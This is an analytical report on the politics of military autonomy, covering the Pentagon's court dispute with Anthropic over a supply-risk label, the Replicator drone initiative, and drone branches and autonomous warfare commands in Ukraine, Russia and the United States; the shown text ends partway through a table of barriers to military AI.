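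On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as intended, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely, but it shaped the model's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the Pentagon would need new versions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the defense secretary's terms or risk the same label.

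War also affected what the judges were willing to do. In April the same court had refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the Pentagon's supply of AI during an active conflict.

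Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon began dropping Anthropic's products before the courts had finished. Its order of 6 March gave staff at most 180 days to remove them, until early September. On 11 September it was still preparing to move its classified AI work elsewhere by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. In October, Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the defence contractor Palantir, said that Claude had been replaced with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon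 has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells software to the Pentagon, so it had a strong interest in making this claim.

The Pentagon therefore lost several months of work to the dispute, but there is no public evidence that the dispute delayed an autonomous weapon. Nothing in the court's account suggests that the Pentagon had a weapon on hold until it could use Claude.

One supplier's refusal can stop a project only if no other supplier can do the job. Suppose four companies could supply an AI model for a weapon, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all four refuse is about 13 per cent. If punishing Anthropic cut each company's chance of refusing to 30 per cent, that figure would fall below 1 per cent. The punishment could therefore matter more for its effect on other companies than for the loss of Claude.

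### Expertise or control?

Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, offer a theory that helps to explain the dispute. Governments need private experts to build military AI, but the more capable those experts are, the harder they are to control. Strict control makes them less useful. Johansen and Kruck argue that rapid technological change pushes a government to give companies freedom, while geopolitical competition pushes it to take charge. They apply this to American policy on autonomous weapons:

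| Period | Technological change | Geopolitical competition | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Moderate | Moderate | Government and companies develop expertise together |
| 2000s to mid-2010s | Strong | Moderate | Voluntary guidelines with little enforcement |
| Mid to late 2010s | Moderate | Strong | Government builds its own expertise |
| Early 2020s | Strong | Strong | Binding rules with penalties |

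They measure competition partly by military spending. The United States spent about 13 times as much as China in the 1990s, seven times as much in 2010 and 3.7 times as much in 2015. They measure technological change by patents and the computing power used to train AI models.

The argument is least convincing for the third period. Johansen and Kruck call technological change moderate in the mid to late 2010s, partly because AI patents levelled off. They contrast this with the early 2020s, when they say training computation doubled every 3.4 months. But OpenAI published that doubling time in 2018, for the largest training runs since 2012. By this measure, change was already very fast, and the theory should have predicted binding rules several years earlier.

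The theory fits the Anthropic dispute better. Competition and technological change were both strong in 2026, and the Pentagon combined a binding contract term with severe penalties. As the theory predicts, it also lost a supplier whose work it admired. The California court found that officials kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately after announcing the penalties, and that the government was still discussing work with the company on its newer Mythos model.

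But a government that tightens its control over companies does not necessarily use weapons with more restraint. Johansen and Kruck are mainly concerned with experts who build too little, or who build things the government does not want. Anthropic's limits would have kept a machine out of a lethal role, so the government removed a brake on military automation when it tightened its control over the company.

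Johansen and Kruck study only the United States and expect their theory to apply to other advanced democracies. China ought to face a similar trade-off, since it also depends on private AI companies. The Party cracked down on China's technology industry from late 2020, but in February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs and encouraged them to expand. Chinese companies may still resist military work quietly. Unitree, whose robot dogs resemble the armed one in Cambodia, says it does not sell to the PLA. But a Chinese company that openly refused the PLA's terms could not expect an independent court to protect it, and outsiders might never hear of the refusal.

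## Did the Replicator initiative overcome resistance from the top?

Replicator only partly overcame resistance. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, promised that the initiative would field thousands of cheap autonomous systems in the US armed forces within two years. By the summer of 2025 the armed forces had received hundreds, with thousands more on order. Some people in the services objected to Replicator, but late budgets, small production lines and unfinished software probably delayed it more.

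### Slow even when nobody objects

American weapons buying is slow even when everyone involved wants the weapon. A combatant command first says what it needs, the Joint Staff checks the request, and a service confirms that a particular weapon would meet it. Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, write in their insiders' history, *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), that agreeing on needs and choosing systems can take one to two years.

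Funding takes about two years to plan, request and approve. Congress often misses its deadline and passes a temporary law that holds spending to the previous year's amounts and purposes, which makes it hard to start anything new. By 2023 the Pentagon had operated under such laws for nearly five of the previous 12 years. The service's programme office also needs the agreement of testers, information officers and budget staff, each of whom can stop a programme but cannot approve it alone, according to Hicks and Sherman.

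Suppose four offices each need eight weeks to examine a drone, and all of them like it. The examinations take 32 weeks if done one after another and eight if done at the same time, and greater enthusiasm for drones would not shorten either schedule.

This kind of inertia delays everything the Pentagon buys, whereas resistance to automation should delay uncrewed systems more than similar crewed ones. In 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered a crash programme to buy thousands of MRAPs, armoured trucks that protect troops from roadside bombs. Gates recalled that no senior official, civilian or military, supported the idea. The trucks had drivers, so the officials' lack of support had nothing to do with automation. Casualties in MRAPs were later about 75 per cent lower than in the Humvees they replaced.

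Inertia and resistance are harder to tell apart when old priorities favour crewed weapons. GAO interviewed 200 defence officials for an audit of the Navy's uncrewed systems and found that these programmes were overlooked when crewed ships and aircraft took priority, according to The Maritime Executive.

### How Hicks launched it

Hicks expected resistance. She had worked in the Pentagon when the Navy weakened its plans for a carrier combat drone, and was surprised to see former advocates of uncrewed aircraft retreat. She and Sherman blame cultural resistance for decades of slow progress with uncrewed systems, although they accept that the Navy's decision on the carrier drone may have been the wisest.

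A small team in Hicks's office began planning Replicator in June 2023, at first under the label "Trojan Horse". The team consulted trusted contacts in every service. The services' leaders agreed to a charter for a steering group that would tackle one urgent military problem at a time, but the charter did not include the name Replicator or mention that autonomous systems would come first. Hicks announced the initiative in a speech on 28 August, and the service secretaries' offices received the full text only the evening before. She wanted to make the commitment public before anyone could weaken it. Fear of China drove the effort, which fits Posen's theory that civilians intervene when a foreign threat grows.

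Hicks promised "multiple thousands" of systems on land, at sea or in the air within 18 to 24 months. They would be "attritable", or cheap enough to lose in battle, and would help offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles.

Hicks's team chose the type of weapon and the deadline, but the services nominated specific systems and ran most of the purchases. Hicks approved the first batch in December 2023. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, coordinated the work. Officials ran many steps at once and might confirm a requirement on one secure call instead of sending a memo from office to office.

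Replicator was to cost about $1 billion over two years, with much of the initial money coming from existing accounts. The Pentagon asked to move $300 million from its 2023 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). Senate appropriators had warned in July 2023 that blanket permission to start programmes outside the normal budget cycle would undermine Congress's control of spending. They eventually supported Replicator, but put over $200 million for it into the regular 2024 budget, which Congress passed six months late. The Pentagon requested another $500 million for 2025, but Congress passed no regular defence budget for that year.

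### Hundreds delivered, thousands on order

The Pentagon has named only some of the systems it bought, including the Switchblade 600 and Altius-600 loitering munitions and two small reconnaissance drones, the Ghost-X and the C-100. It also bought uncrewed boats and hired seven companies to write software for autonomy and for controlling many systems together. By November 2024 more than 30 companies had won contracts, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defence industry.

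Replicator clearly increased the number of uncrewed systems, but it is much less clear that it handed the choice of targets to machines. The Altius still needs an operator's approval. Bajak reported in 2023 that Replicator would probably speed up decisions about which AI the Pentagon could trust in weapons, but the public record does not show what officials decided. The Congressional Research Service lists compliance with Directive 3000.09 among the questions for Congress.

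T. S. Allen, who managed the drone part of Replicator until early summer 2025, has given the best public account of deliveries. At an event that August, transcribed in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), he said that "hundreds of drones" had reached troops by the time he left and that thousands more were on contract. He stressed that the drones had gone to operational forces, not just to an exercise.

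Several later reports repeat the figure of hundreds, but they are not fully independent. The Congressional Research Service took it from a former official's remark at the Brookings event, and The Washington Times (2025) cited the Congressional Research Service. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) found several current and former officials who suggested a similar total, but the Pentagon would not confirm it.

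Whether Replicator succeeded also depends on whether drones are counted when they are ordered, delivered or ready for use. If the Pentagon had ordered 4,000 drones, received 600 and trained units to use 400, it would have met a target of 3,000 by orders, but reached only 20 per cent of it by deliveries and about 13 per cent by drones ready for use. Allen treated the thousands on contract as part of "mission accomplished", although Hicks had promised systems in the field. The exact target is classified, and executives at some companies with Replicator contracts did not know it.

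Official audits have not settled the question. The DOD Office of Inspector General announced in July 2024 that it would examine how well the services and the Defense Innovation Unit had chosen systems for US forces in the Indo-Pacific. It finished its *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) in September 2025, just after Replicator's two-year deadline, but classified the whole report. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) called for better ways to assess the unit's progress. The Congressional Research Service asked whether the drones could fly far enough for a war in the Pacific and cope with its weather. It also reported that some members of Congress had struggled to get information about the initiative.

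Hicks and Sherman say that Replicator was on track when Hicks left office in January 2025, and that they do not know whether it later met its goal. They have an interest in the initiative's reputation, but the contracts make their claim that it was on track plausible.

### What held it up?

The services caused some of Replicator's problems. At the steering group's first meeting, some service leaders wanted more market research, and one wanted a definition of "attritable" that would not conflict with their service's other plans. The Washington Times, which interviewed a dozen people, reported turf wars and said that some services disliked the Defense Innovation Unit. A former official told the paper that the unit bought drones itself when the services' purchases fell during the change of administration in 2025. The drop might have been resistance, but the services may have been waiting for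 instructions. Another former official said that the new administration at first gave Replicator an extremely low priority.

The services nominated the systems, so a service that disliked a particular drone could leave it off the list. Replicator is therefore better evidence of how fast leaders can expand programmes that services already accept than of whether they can force unwanted ones on them. But for most of the second batch, Hicks made whoever nominated a system find the money for it, and the services still nominated systems, so some of their acceptance was real.

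Production was a problem even for popular systems. Aditi Kumar, formerly the Defense Innovation Unit's second-in-command, recalled that AeroVironment was still producing Switchblades in single digits when Replicator took them on. High winds and wildfires in California also interrupted the company's work. Some newer companies had only prototypes.

Software proved harder than Kumar had expected. She said she first concentrated on getting more drones and later realised that making them work together was the greater challenge. Controlling more than about 30 at once is much harder than controlling fewer. Engineers also needed data from tests and operations to develop the software, and Allen's team spent about six months collecting it from across the Pentagon.

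Secrecy protected Replicator from Chinese spies and, before the launch, from opponents in the Pentagon, but it made the initiative harder to explain and defend. The Defense Innovation Unit had no authority to classify information, so another office had to write the security rules, which were not ready until spring 2024. Hicks and Sherman concede that announcing the total cost earlier might have prevented some criticism.

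Nobody has published a breakdown of how many months each problem delayed Replicator, but production and software problems would have slowed it even if every service had been eager. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told a House hearing in October 2023 that the Pentagon's normal buying system could not meet Replicator's timetable except in very limited circumstances.

### From $226 million to $54.6 billion

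In 2025 Hegseth's Pentagon moved Replicator to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, within Special Operations Command, and its counter-drone work to a separate task force. A Pentagon statement in The Washington Times (2025) described Replicator as going "around the existing system", which Hegseth's reforms were supposed to make unnecessary. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) says that by 2025 Replicator was struggling without a permanent home or consistent funding.

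The new group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration requested up to $54.6 billion for 2027 (DefenseScoop, 2026), about 240 times as much. But the request relied on a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (Washington Technology, 2026) reported in August that none of the regular defence spending bills included the reconciliation money.

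The House Appropriations Committee offered the group $1 billion, more than four times its 2026 budget but less than 2 per cent of the request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objected to paying for long-term needs with one-off money. It noted that almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation law, the government had committed only half of the funds.

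Legislators were defending the annual budget process, which gives them more control over spending, and none of this shows that they opposed autonomous weapons. The regular bills also left out $40.6 billion of reconciliation money for the defence industry's production capacity, and the Senate committee added about $92 billion to the regular budget request for priorities that included drones.

In July 2026 Hegseth also took authority from the services by creating a single manager for uncrewed systems, who reports directly to Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the manager would take over much of the services' work on these systems, covering all ground vehicles, small aircraft and almost all vessels. The job also includes swarming software and counter-drone systems, according to Collins (2026). Hegseth's order, the Department of War's *Establishment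 of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, states that rivals together make millions of uncrewed systems a year while the United States has been slow to field them.

The new manager's authority over aircraft is limited to small ones, which appears to leave the Collaborative Combat Aircraft with the Air Force. If so, the manager will have the least power over the drones that matter most to fighter pilots. Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would centralise authority further.

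In August the Department of the Navy (2026) created its own manager for robotic systems to work with the Pentagon's. It blamed years of fragmented requirements and purchasing for slow deliveries. The public record does not yet show whether the Navy manager will speed up orders from the Pentagon or give the Navy a stronger position to bargain over them.

### After the sponsor leaves

Civilian control makes it more likely that civilians get their way, but it does not determine what they want. Under presidents of both parties, Gates, Hicks and Hegseth used their authority to get more uncrewed systems. Legislators, who are also civilians, supported Replicator but insisted on procedures that slowed it. Civilian control therefore slows automation only when the civilians in power want to go more slowly or put other goals first.

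Critics can reply that the services will neglect programmes that bypass them once the programmes' sponsors leave. Drones need operators, instructors, spare parts and software updates for years after a deputy secretary has gone. Hicks and Sherman argue that a task force Gates had set up to find surveillance aircraft did little to change the services lastingly because it was so centralised. That was one reason they left most of Replicator's purchases to the services. Hegseth's single manager partly reverses that choice, which may speed up decisions but give the services less reason to maintain the resulting systems.

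Even Hicks's approach left gaps. Several services would share the software for controlling mixed groups of drones, and Kumar said the Pentagon still had to work out who would own and maintain it. General David Berger, a former head of the Marine Corps, said that training bases need drones too, so that troops do not first see one in the field. Bryan Clark argued in testimony published by the Hudson Institute that Replicator could deliver new solutions only if uncrewed systems joined the main force rather than serving as extensions of crewed ships and aircraft.

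Service culture could make this difficult. Allen said cheap drones are good at denying an enemy the use of an area, but almost nobody in the US armed forces sees that as their main job. They want to control the air, land or sea themselves. Officers who think this way may accept drones as extras but cut them first when money is short.

Replicator did find some users. Allen described an Army brigade commander who had no modern drones when he took charge but a year later counted Replicator's among his most lethal weapons in exercises. The commander's staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing, and those fixes will require continued funding.

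Replicator also outlasted Hicks. In December 2025 the admiral in charge of US forces in the Indo-Pacific said of it, "It's alive." But this is only weak evidence that it has become established in the services, because Hegseth wanted more drones too. A harder test would be a defense secretary who did not care about drones and let the services decide whether to keep paying for them.

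## Do new branches and commands get round the old services?

A new technology may do better in an organisation of its own than in a service that prefers to spend its money and promotions elsewhere. Ukraine created a separate drone branch of its armed forces in 2024, and Russia did the same in 2025. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a looser American equivalent, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Ukraine's branch has grown quickly and put drone specialists in senior posts, though the impressive figures for what it destroys come from the Ukrainian armed forces. There is much less evidence that separate organisations lead armed forces to hand more decisions to machines.

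### Why give drones their own organisation?

In an ordinary army, a drone officer competes for money with officers who want tanks and guns, and officers from those older branches largely decide who becomes a general. A separate drone branch can have its own budget and promote its own people, which gives younger officers the career path that Rosen thought innovation needed. Its commander can also argue for drones when the armed forces divide their budget.

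A separate branch or command can also keep specialists in their jobs when commanders short of infantry are tempted to reassign them. In September 2024, two well-known Russian drone operators, Dmitry Lysakovsky and Sergei Gritsai, died in an infantry assault in eastern Ukraine after their commander broke up their drone unit. Lysakovsky had recorded a video blaming the commander, and the public outcry led Defence Minister Andrei Belousov to order an inquiry.

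Creating a separate service can weaken support for the older ones, as it did with Britain's Royal Air Force. The government formed it in April 1918 by merging the army's and navy's air arms, after German bombers had raided London and the two arms had competed for engines. Its leaders then had to prove that it deserved to survive. They favoured strategic bombing, which neither older service could claim, and gave less attention to supporting troops and to naval aircraft. The Royal Navy did not regain full control of its carrier aircraft until 1939, by which time they lagged well behind American and Japanese ones.

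Hollenbeck writes in *How to Transform the Army for Drone Warfare* that the American army made a similar mistake with aircraft and the opposite one with tanks. Its aviators had their own arm, came to believe that aircraft could win wars alone, and worked badly with ground troops in the Second World War. Its tanks had no arm of their own between 1920 and 1940.

The older services may also spend less on a technology once another organization is responsible for it. Suppose they spend $10 billion a year on drones, and a new command receives another $6 billion. If the services then cut their drone spending to $7 billion, the total rises only to $13 billion. If the command's money later runs out and the services do not reverse their cuts, the total falls to $7 billion, which is less than before the reform.

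### Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces

President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the creation of the Unmanned Systems Forces on 6 February 2024. He said drones had proved effective on land, at sea and in the air, and he wanted dedicated posts and units, better training, a system for collecting lessons from combat, and more production. None of these reasons implied that the older branches disliked drones. Ukrainian brigades were already flying them in large numbers, but their equipment and training varied widely.

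Some soldiers worried that a new headquarters would add paperwork and take the best crews from brigades that depended on them. Ukraine avoided much of this danger by letting brigades keep their own drone units, so infantry commanders still have reason to care about drones.

Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi became the branch's first commander in June 2024. According to Hollenbeck, Sukharevskyi told *The Economist* the next month that drones had brought the biggest change in military organisation since the creation of air forces, but that other kinds of troops would "continue to be just as important". This was a modest claim for the head of a new branch, unlike those of the early air force leaders.

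Robert Brovdi, a businessman who volunteered in 2022 and built up a drone unit called Magyar's Birds, replaced Sukharevskyi in June 2025. He rose from volunteer to head of a branch in just over three years, which a drone specialist could hardly have done in the artillery.

The branch has about 2.5 per cent of the armed forces' personnel, according to Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем* ("Unmanned Systems Forces"). Zelensky said in January 2025 that Ukraine had about 880,000 troops, so 2.5 per cent would be roughly 22,000 people. The branch is still growing. In September 2026, unofficial sources said Ukraine was forming another drone brigade, the 446th (Stanovych 2026, *Second drone brigade in two months*). It would be the second new one that year.

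### Does 2.5 per cent of the army score 35 per cent of the hits?

Radio Svoboda also reports the claim that this 2.5 per cent accounts for 35 per cent of hits on enemy targets. If that is literally true, the branch scores about 21 times as many hits per person as the rest of the armed forces.

That comparison overstates the branch's advantage, because many people elsewhere have jobs that do not involve attacking anything. A fairer comparison is with drone units in ordinary brigades. If those units had 7.5 per cent of all personnel and scored 50 per cent of the hits, members of the drone branch would score about twice as many hits each as their counterparts in the brigades. Some of this advantage would arise because the branch took in units that were already among Ukraine's best, including Brovdi's own.

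The branch also says it killed or wounded 2,699 Russian infantry in the first five days of October 2026, or about 540 a day (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine’s drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*). On 10 November it announced a one-day record of 806 Russian troops hit, including 295 killed (NV, 2026, *Ukraine’s drone forces report record 806 Russian troops hit in one day*).

Brovdi says the true toll is higher, because his pilots count only losses verified in Delta, the military's battlefield information system. Drone video makes these claims easier to check than most wartime claims, but the people checking them belong to the same armed forces. Recorded hits also earn Ukrainian units points that they can exchange for new drones, so units have a reason to claim doubtful hits. Two crews that attack the same vehicle may both count it.

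Independent analysts agree that drones do much of the damage. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Their estimate covers drone crews throughout the Ukrainian forces, so it does not confirm the branch's share. They also found that 60 to 80 per cent of small attack drones failed to reach their targets, and that drones worked best in combination with artillery.

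### Russia's drone branch

Belousov proposed a separate Russian drone branch in December 2024, and a senior officer said in November 2025 that it was in place. Its best-known part is Rubikon, a centre that the defence ministry set up in 2024 to develop drone tactics and train other units. Western analysts credit Rubikon with hunting down Ukrainian drone crews and making Ukrainian supply roads far more dangerous.

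Ukraine's drone branch grew by taking in units that had earned reputations at the front, while Russia's grew as the defence ministry built up a well-funded centre and spread its methods. Both countries also left drones with ordinary infantry, tank and artillery units.

Russia's branch may be much larger. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in January 2026 that it had about 80,000 people and planned to double that year. But an enemy general is a poor source for such a figure, and the two countries may count different kinds of units. Russian recruiters have promised students who join the branch that they will serve only with drones, which suggests that students don't trust the army to keep specialists out of the infantry.

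### The US Army and the drone corps

In May 2024 members of the US House Armed Services Committee proposed a Drone Corps as one of the Army's basic branches, alongside the infantry and the artillery. The corps would have managed the Army's drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds and its defences against drones, and recruited and trained people for both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposal to Create a U.S. Army Drone Corps* (2024).

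Army leaders immediately objected to the House proposal for a drone branch. Under Secretary Gabe Camarillo said that every kind of unit would have to use drones and defend against them, according to Breaking Defense's *Army leader dismisses House proposal for drone branch creation* (2024). He also thought it was too early to create a branch while the Army was still experimenting. General Randy George, the chief of staff, told lawmakers that drones would be "resident in every formation at every echelon", according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. President Biden's White House warned of "an unwarranted degree of specialization" and noted that the Army secretary could already create branches, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The House passed the proposal in June, but negotiators left it out of the final law.

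The Army was probably defending its right to organise itself more than resisting drones. George spent much of his time as chief of staff trying to get drones to ordinary soldiers. The Army treated small drones much like machine guns, as weapons that any unit might carry.

Hollenbeck, who also considered a drone corps premature, notes that machine guns did once have their own organisation. A year into the First World War, British units still had not worked out how to use them against a comparable enemy. The army created a Machine Gun Corps to develop better tactics, and disbanded it in the early 1920s after other units had learned them. Hollenbeck therefore proposes a deployable drone unit within an existing division or corps.

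The Army briefly had something similar. In November 2025 it set up a 600-soldier unit within the 173rd Airborne Brigade in Europe that built its own drones and practised Ukrainian methods. Hegseth removed George without explanation in April 2026. George's acting successor, General Christopher LaNeve, later ordered the unit to become airborne infantry again, according to Finley (2026, *Senators say scrapping specialized Army drone unit ignored the fact*). Four lawmakers from both parties asked what analysis supported the order and whether it came from the Army or the Pentagon.

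LaNeve may have had good reasons, and his order fits the view that drones belong in every unit. But it shows how easily a general can end an experiment that has no legal protection. Closing a branch that Congress had written into law would have been much harder.

### A robotics command in the Senate

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee considered whether to create a new service for uncrewed systems, create a combatant command, or leave the work to existing organisations. An official told reporters that the committee chose a command after a "very long, very spirited" debate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. The committee's draft defence bill would allow, but not require, the Pentagon to create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command under a four-star officer.

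Ukraine's drone branch and Replicator's problems both partly inspired the proposal for a combatant command for unmanned systems. A committee staffer said that Replicator's managers had bought drones without settling how to form units around them and deliver those units to commanders, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). The new command would form and deliver the units at first and later hand that work to the services, much as the British army did with machine guns. The handover would require the command's staff to give up much of their power.

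Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, supported the amendment but voted against the bill as a whole, according to Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026).

### Hegseth's Autonomous Warfare Command

In April 2026, DefenseScoop reported, Hegseth told a House committee that he would soon announce a "sub-unified command", which would have come under an existing combatant command. On 30 September he instead announced a full combatant command with "service-like authorities", including its own people, budget and power to buy equipment.

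The closest precedent is US Special Operations Command. Congress ordered its creation in 1986 over Pentagon objections, because the services had neglected special forces, and gave it money for equipment that only those forces need. But the services still supply its people and control much of their careers. A drone command with the same powers would also depend on the services for its operators.

Project Agincourt is the team preparing the new command. Hegseth named it after the battle of 1415 in which English archers defeated a larger French army. Its chief executive is Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, and its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Vincent reports these target dates from their memorandum of 30 November:

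- **4 December 2026:** direct the services on career fields for robotics.
- **31 December 2026:** consult Congress on the command's powers to buy equipment and act like a service.
- **7 January 2027:** send President Trump a nominee for commander.
- **1 October 2027:** have the command working in a basic form.

The career fields may outlast any headquarters, because people trained in them will stay in the services after Hegseth leaves. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Hegseth as saying that the armed forces need "institutional knowledge and career paths" for autonomous warfare. But a career field does not guarantee promotion, as the Air Force's drone pilots discovered.

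The day after Hegseth's speech, the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the creation of an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026) reports that he also ordered the Army to appoint one official to oversee buying autonomous systems and to open drone specialist jobs in more units. Telle may simply have been carrying out Hegseth's wishes. He may also have wanted the Army to have its own organisation in place before the separate new command could take over the work. Such rivalry could still speed up purchases, as it did when the Air Force took the Predator from other services.

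### Congress and the critics

The new command needs legislation, and the Senate draft would provide only some of what Hegseth wants. It would grant "limited acquisition authorities" for experimenting and for buying drones already on the market, which is less than a service has. The start-up money is also uncertain because it depends on a reconciliation bill that may not pass (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*). If Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already holds, but he cannot appropriate money for the command.

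Most of the detailed criticism predates Hegseth's announcement and concerns the Senate's version. Responsible Statecraft's *Critics slam idea to create US combatant command for robots* notes that the Pentagon had recently considered cutting its combatant commands from 11 to eight. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute predicted the new command would act as "a sales team for robotics and autonomous systems". Gary Sampson, a retired Marine officer, expected it to seek a wider mission and thought many of its functions would survive even if the headquarters closed.

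David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, feared that central control would make autonomous systems less responsive to the commanders who need them most. His institute receives money from weapons contractors, but contractors could profit whether or not control is centralized.

Former defence officials told The Intercept that Hegseth's plan was ripe for waste, fraud and abuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The Intercept also reported that the design of the command's purchasing powers would prevent effective oversight. Serving officers have good reason to keep any objections private after George's unexplained removal, so their silence would not show that they agree.

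### Resistance or poor coordination?

| Organisation | Main role | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces | Specialist drone units, while brigades keep their own | Active since 2024 |
| Russia's drone branch | Specialist drone units, while other units keep their own | Active since 2025 |
| US Army Drone Corps | People and programmes for small and medium drones | Dropped in 2024 |
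| Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command | Testing, some purchases and forming units | In the Senate's draft defence bill |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | People, money and purchases across the services | Planned for October 2027 |

Poor coordination explains the new Ukrainian and Russian branches better than resistance does, because ordinary units in both armies were already using drones heavily. The American case is more mixed. Senate staff complained mainly about scattered programmes, while Hegseth said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Scattered programmes and slow processes could both exist even if every officer wanted more drones.

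But Hegseth also wants to give the command its own budget and the power to buy equipment, which suggests he does not trust the services to give drones priority. If better coordination were his only aim, common software standards and shared test data might achieve much of it without a twelfth combatant command.

### More drones or more delegation?

*Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that West and Strasiser plan to judge success by how quickly troops with a problem get a solution that works on the battlefield and that industry can produce in quantity. By that measure, a remotely piloted drone counts as much as one that selects its own targets. The emphasis on quantity could still encourage delegation to machines, because a force with tens of thousands of drones may not have enough people to steer them all.

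The Senate draft would give its robotics command special powers over testing, though the command's autonomous weapons would still need whatever approvals Directive 3000.09 requires. If these powers let the command test its own weapons, people whose success depends on speed would also be responsible for finding faults.

A drone branch could also slow delegation to software. Ukraine's branch publicises its pilots' hits and owes much of its prestige to their skill. Its officers could become a new pilot community, eager for more drones but reluctant to let software choose the targets. The branch's published figures do not show whether this is happening, because they do not separate attacks by human pilots from those in which software chose the target. Ukraine's shortage of soldiers, however, is a reason to delegate more.

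Armed forces can also delegate targeting decisions to software without creating a new drone organisation. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software combining sensor data, selecting targets and deciding when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Staff in any American headquarters that uses Maven can come to rely more on its recommendations, regardless of which organisation buys the drones.

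## Do these brakes hold when competition intensifies?

War against a strong enemy can remove political brakes quickly, but peacetime rivalry seems to have a much weaker effect. After Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from a year or more to as little as two weeks. The United States kept its approval rules for autonomous weapons as competition with China and Russia grew, and its leaders turned against them only after a change of government. Even in Ukraine, people still fly most drones because the software is not good enough to replace them.

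### An invented example of a delay in peace and war

Suppose resistance delays a weapon by eight years, and the chance of a major war is 2 per cent each year. The chance that war breaks out during the delay is

*1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 15%*

The delay will therefore probably end before any war in which its effect could be seen. But if the yearly chance of war is 10 per cent, the chance of war during the delay rises to about 57 per cent. Once war has begun, every further month of delay does some harm.

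The people who delay a weapon may benefit every year, but the delay harms their country only if war comes. Suppose a service's leaders value each year of delay at 1 unit and would lose 30 units if war caught them without the weapon. At a 2 per cent chance of war, the expected loss from another year's delay is 0.6 units, so they keep stalling. At 10 per cent it is 3 units, and they stop. Delay stops being worthwhile for them at about 3.3 per cent, so a small rise in the chance of war could end resistance that had lasted for decades. Posen's theory predicts a similar pattern, except that civilians force the change.

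The example leaves out several things:

- **The kind of war.** A war against a weaker enemy may not require the delayed weapon.
- **Warning.** Leaders who see a war coming may end the delay early, though perhaps too late to build the weapon and train people to use it.
- **The value of the weapon.** If it does not work, the delay may have saved money and lives.
- **The effect of automation on the chance of war.** If removing the brake raised the yearly chance from 2 to 3 per cent, the chance of war over eight years would rise from 15 to 22 per cent.

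### Eight barriers to military AI

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, examines which barriers would survive a total war against an equally strong enemy. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, used autonomous drones as a case study and drew on his own service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, Ukraine's armed forces, defence companies and universities. His predictions are judgements based on examples, and he does not estimate how many months of delay each barrier causes.

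The last column below distinguishes barriers of will from barriers of skill, supply or reliability. Only barriers of will are brakes in the political sense, because someone in authority could remove them by deciding to. A supply barrier such as the lack of a battery industry would take more than a month to remove even if a minister ordered it.

| Barrier | Example | Steckler's expectation in a total war | Mainly a matter of |
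|---|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models perform about 30% worse on small onboard computers than in the lab | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain | Reliability |
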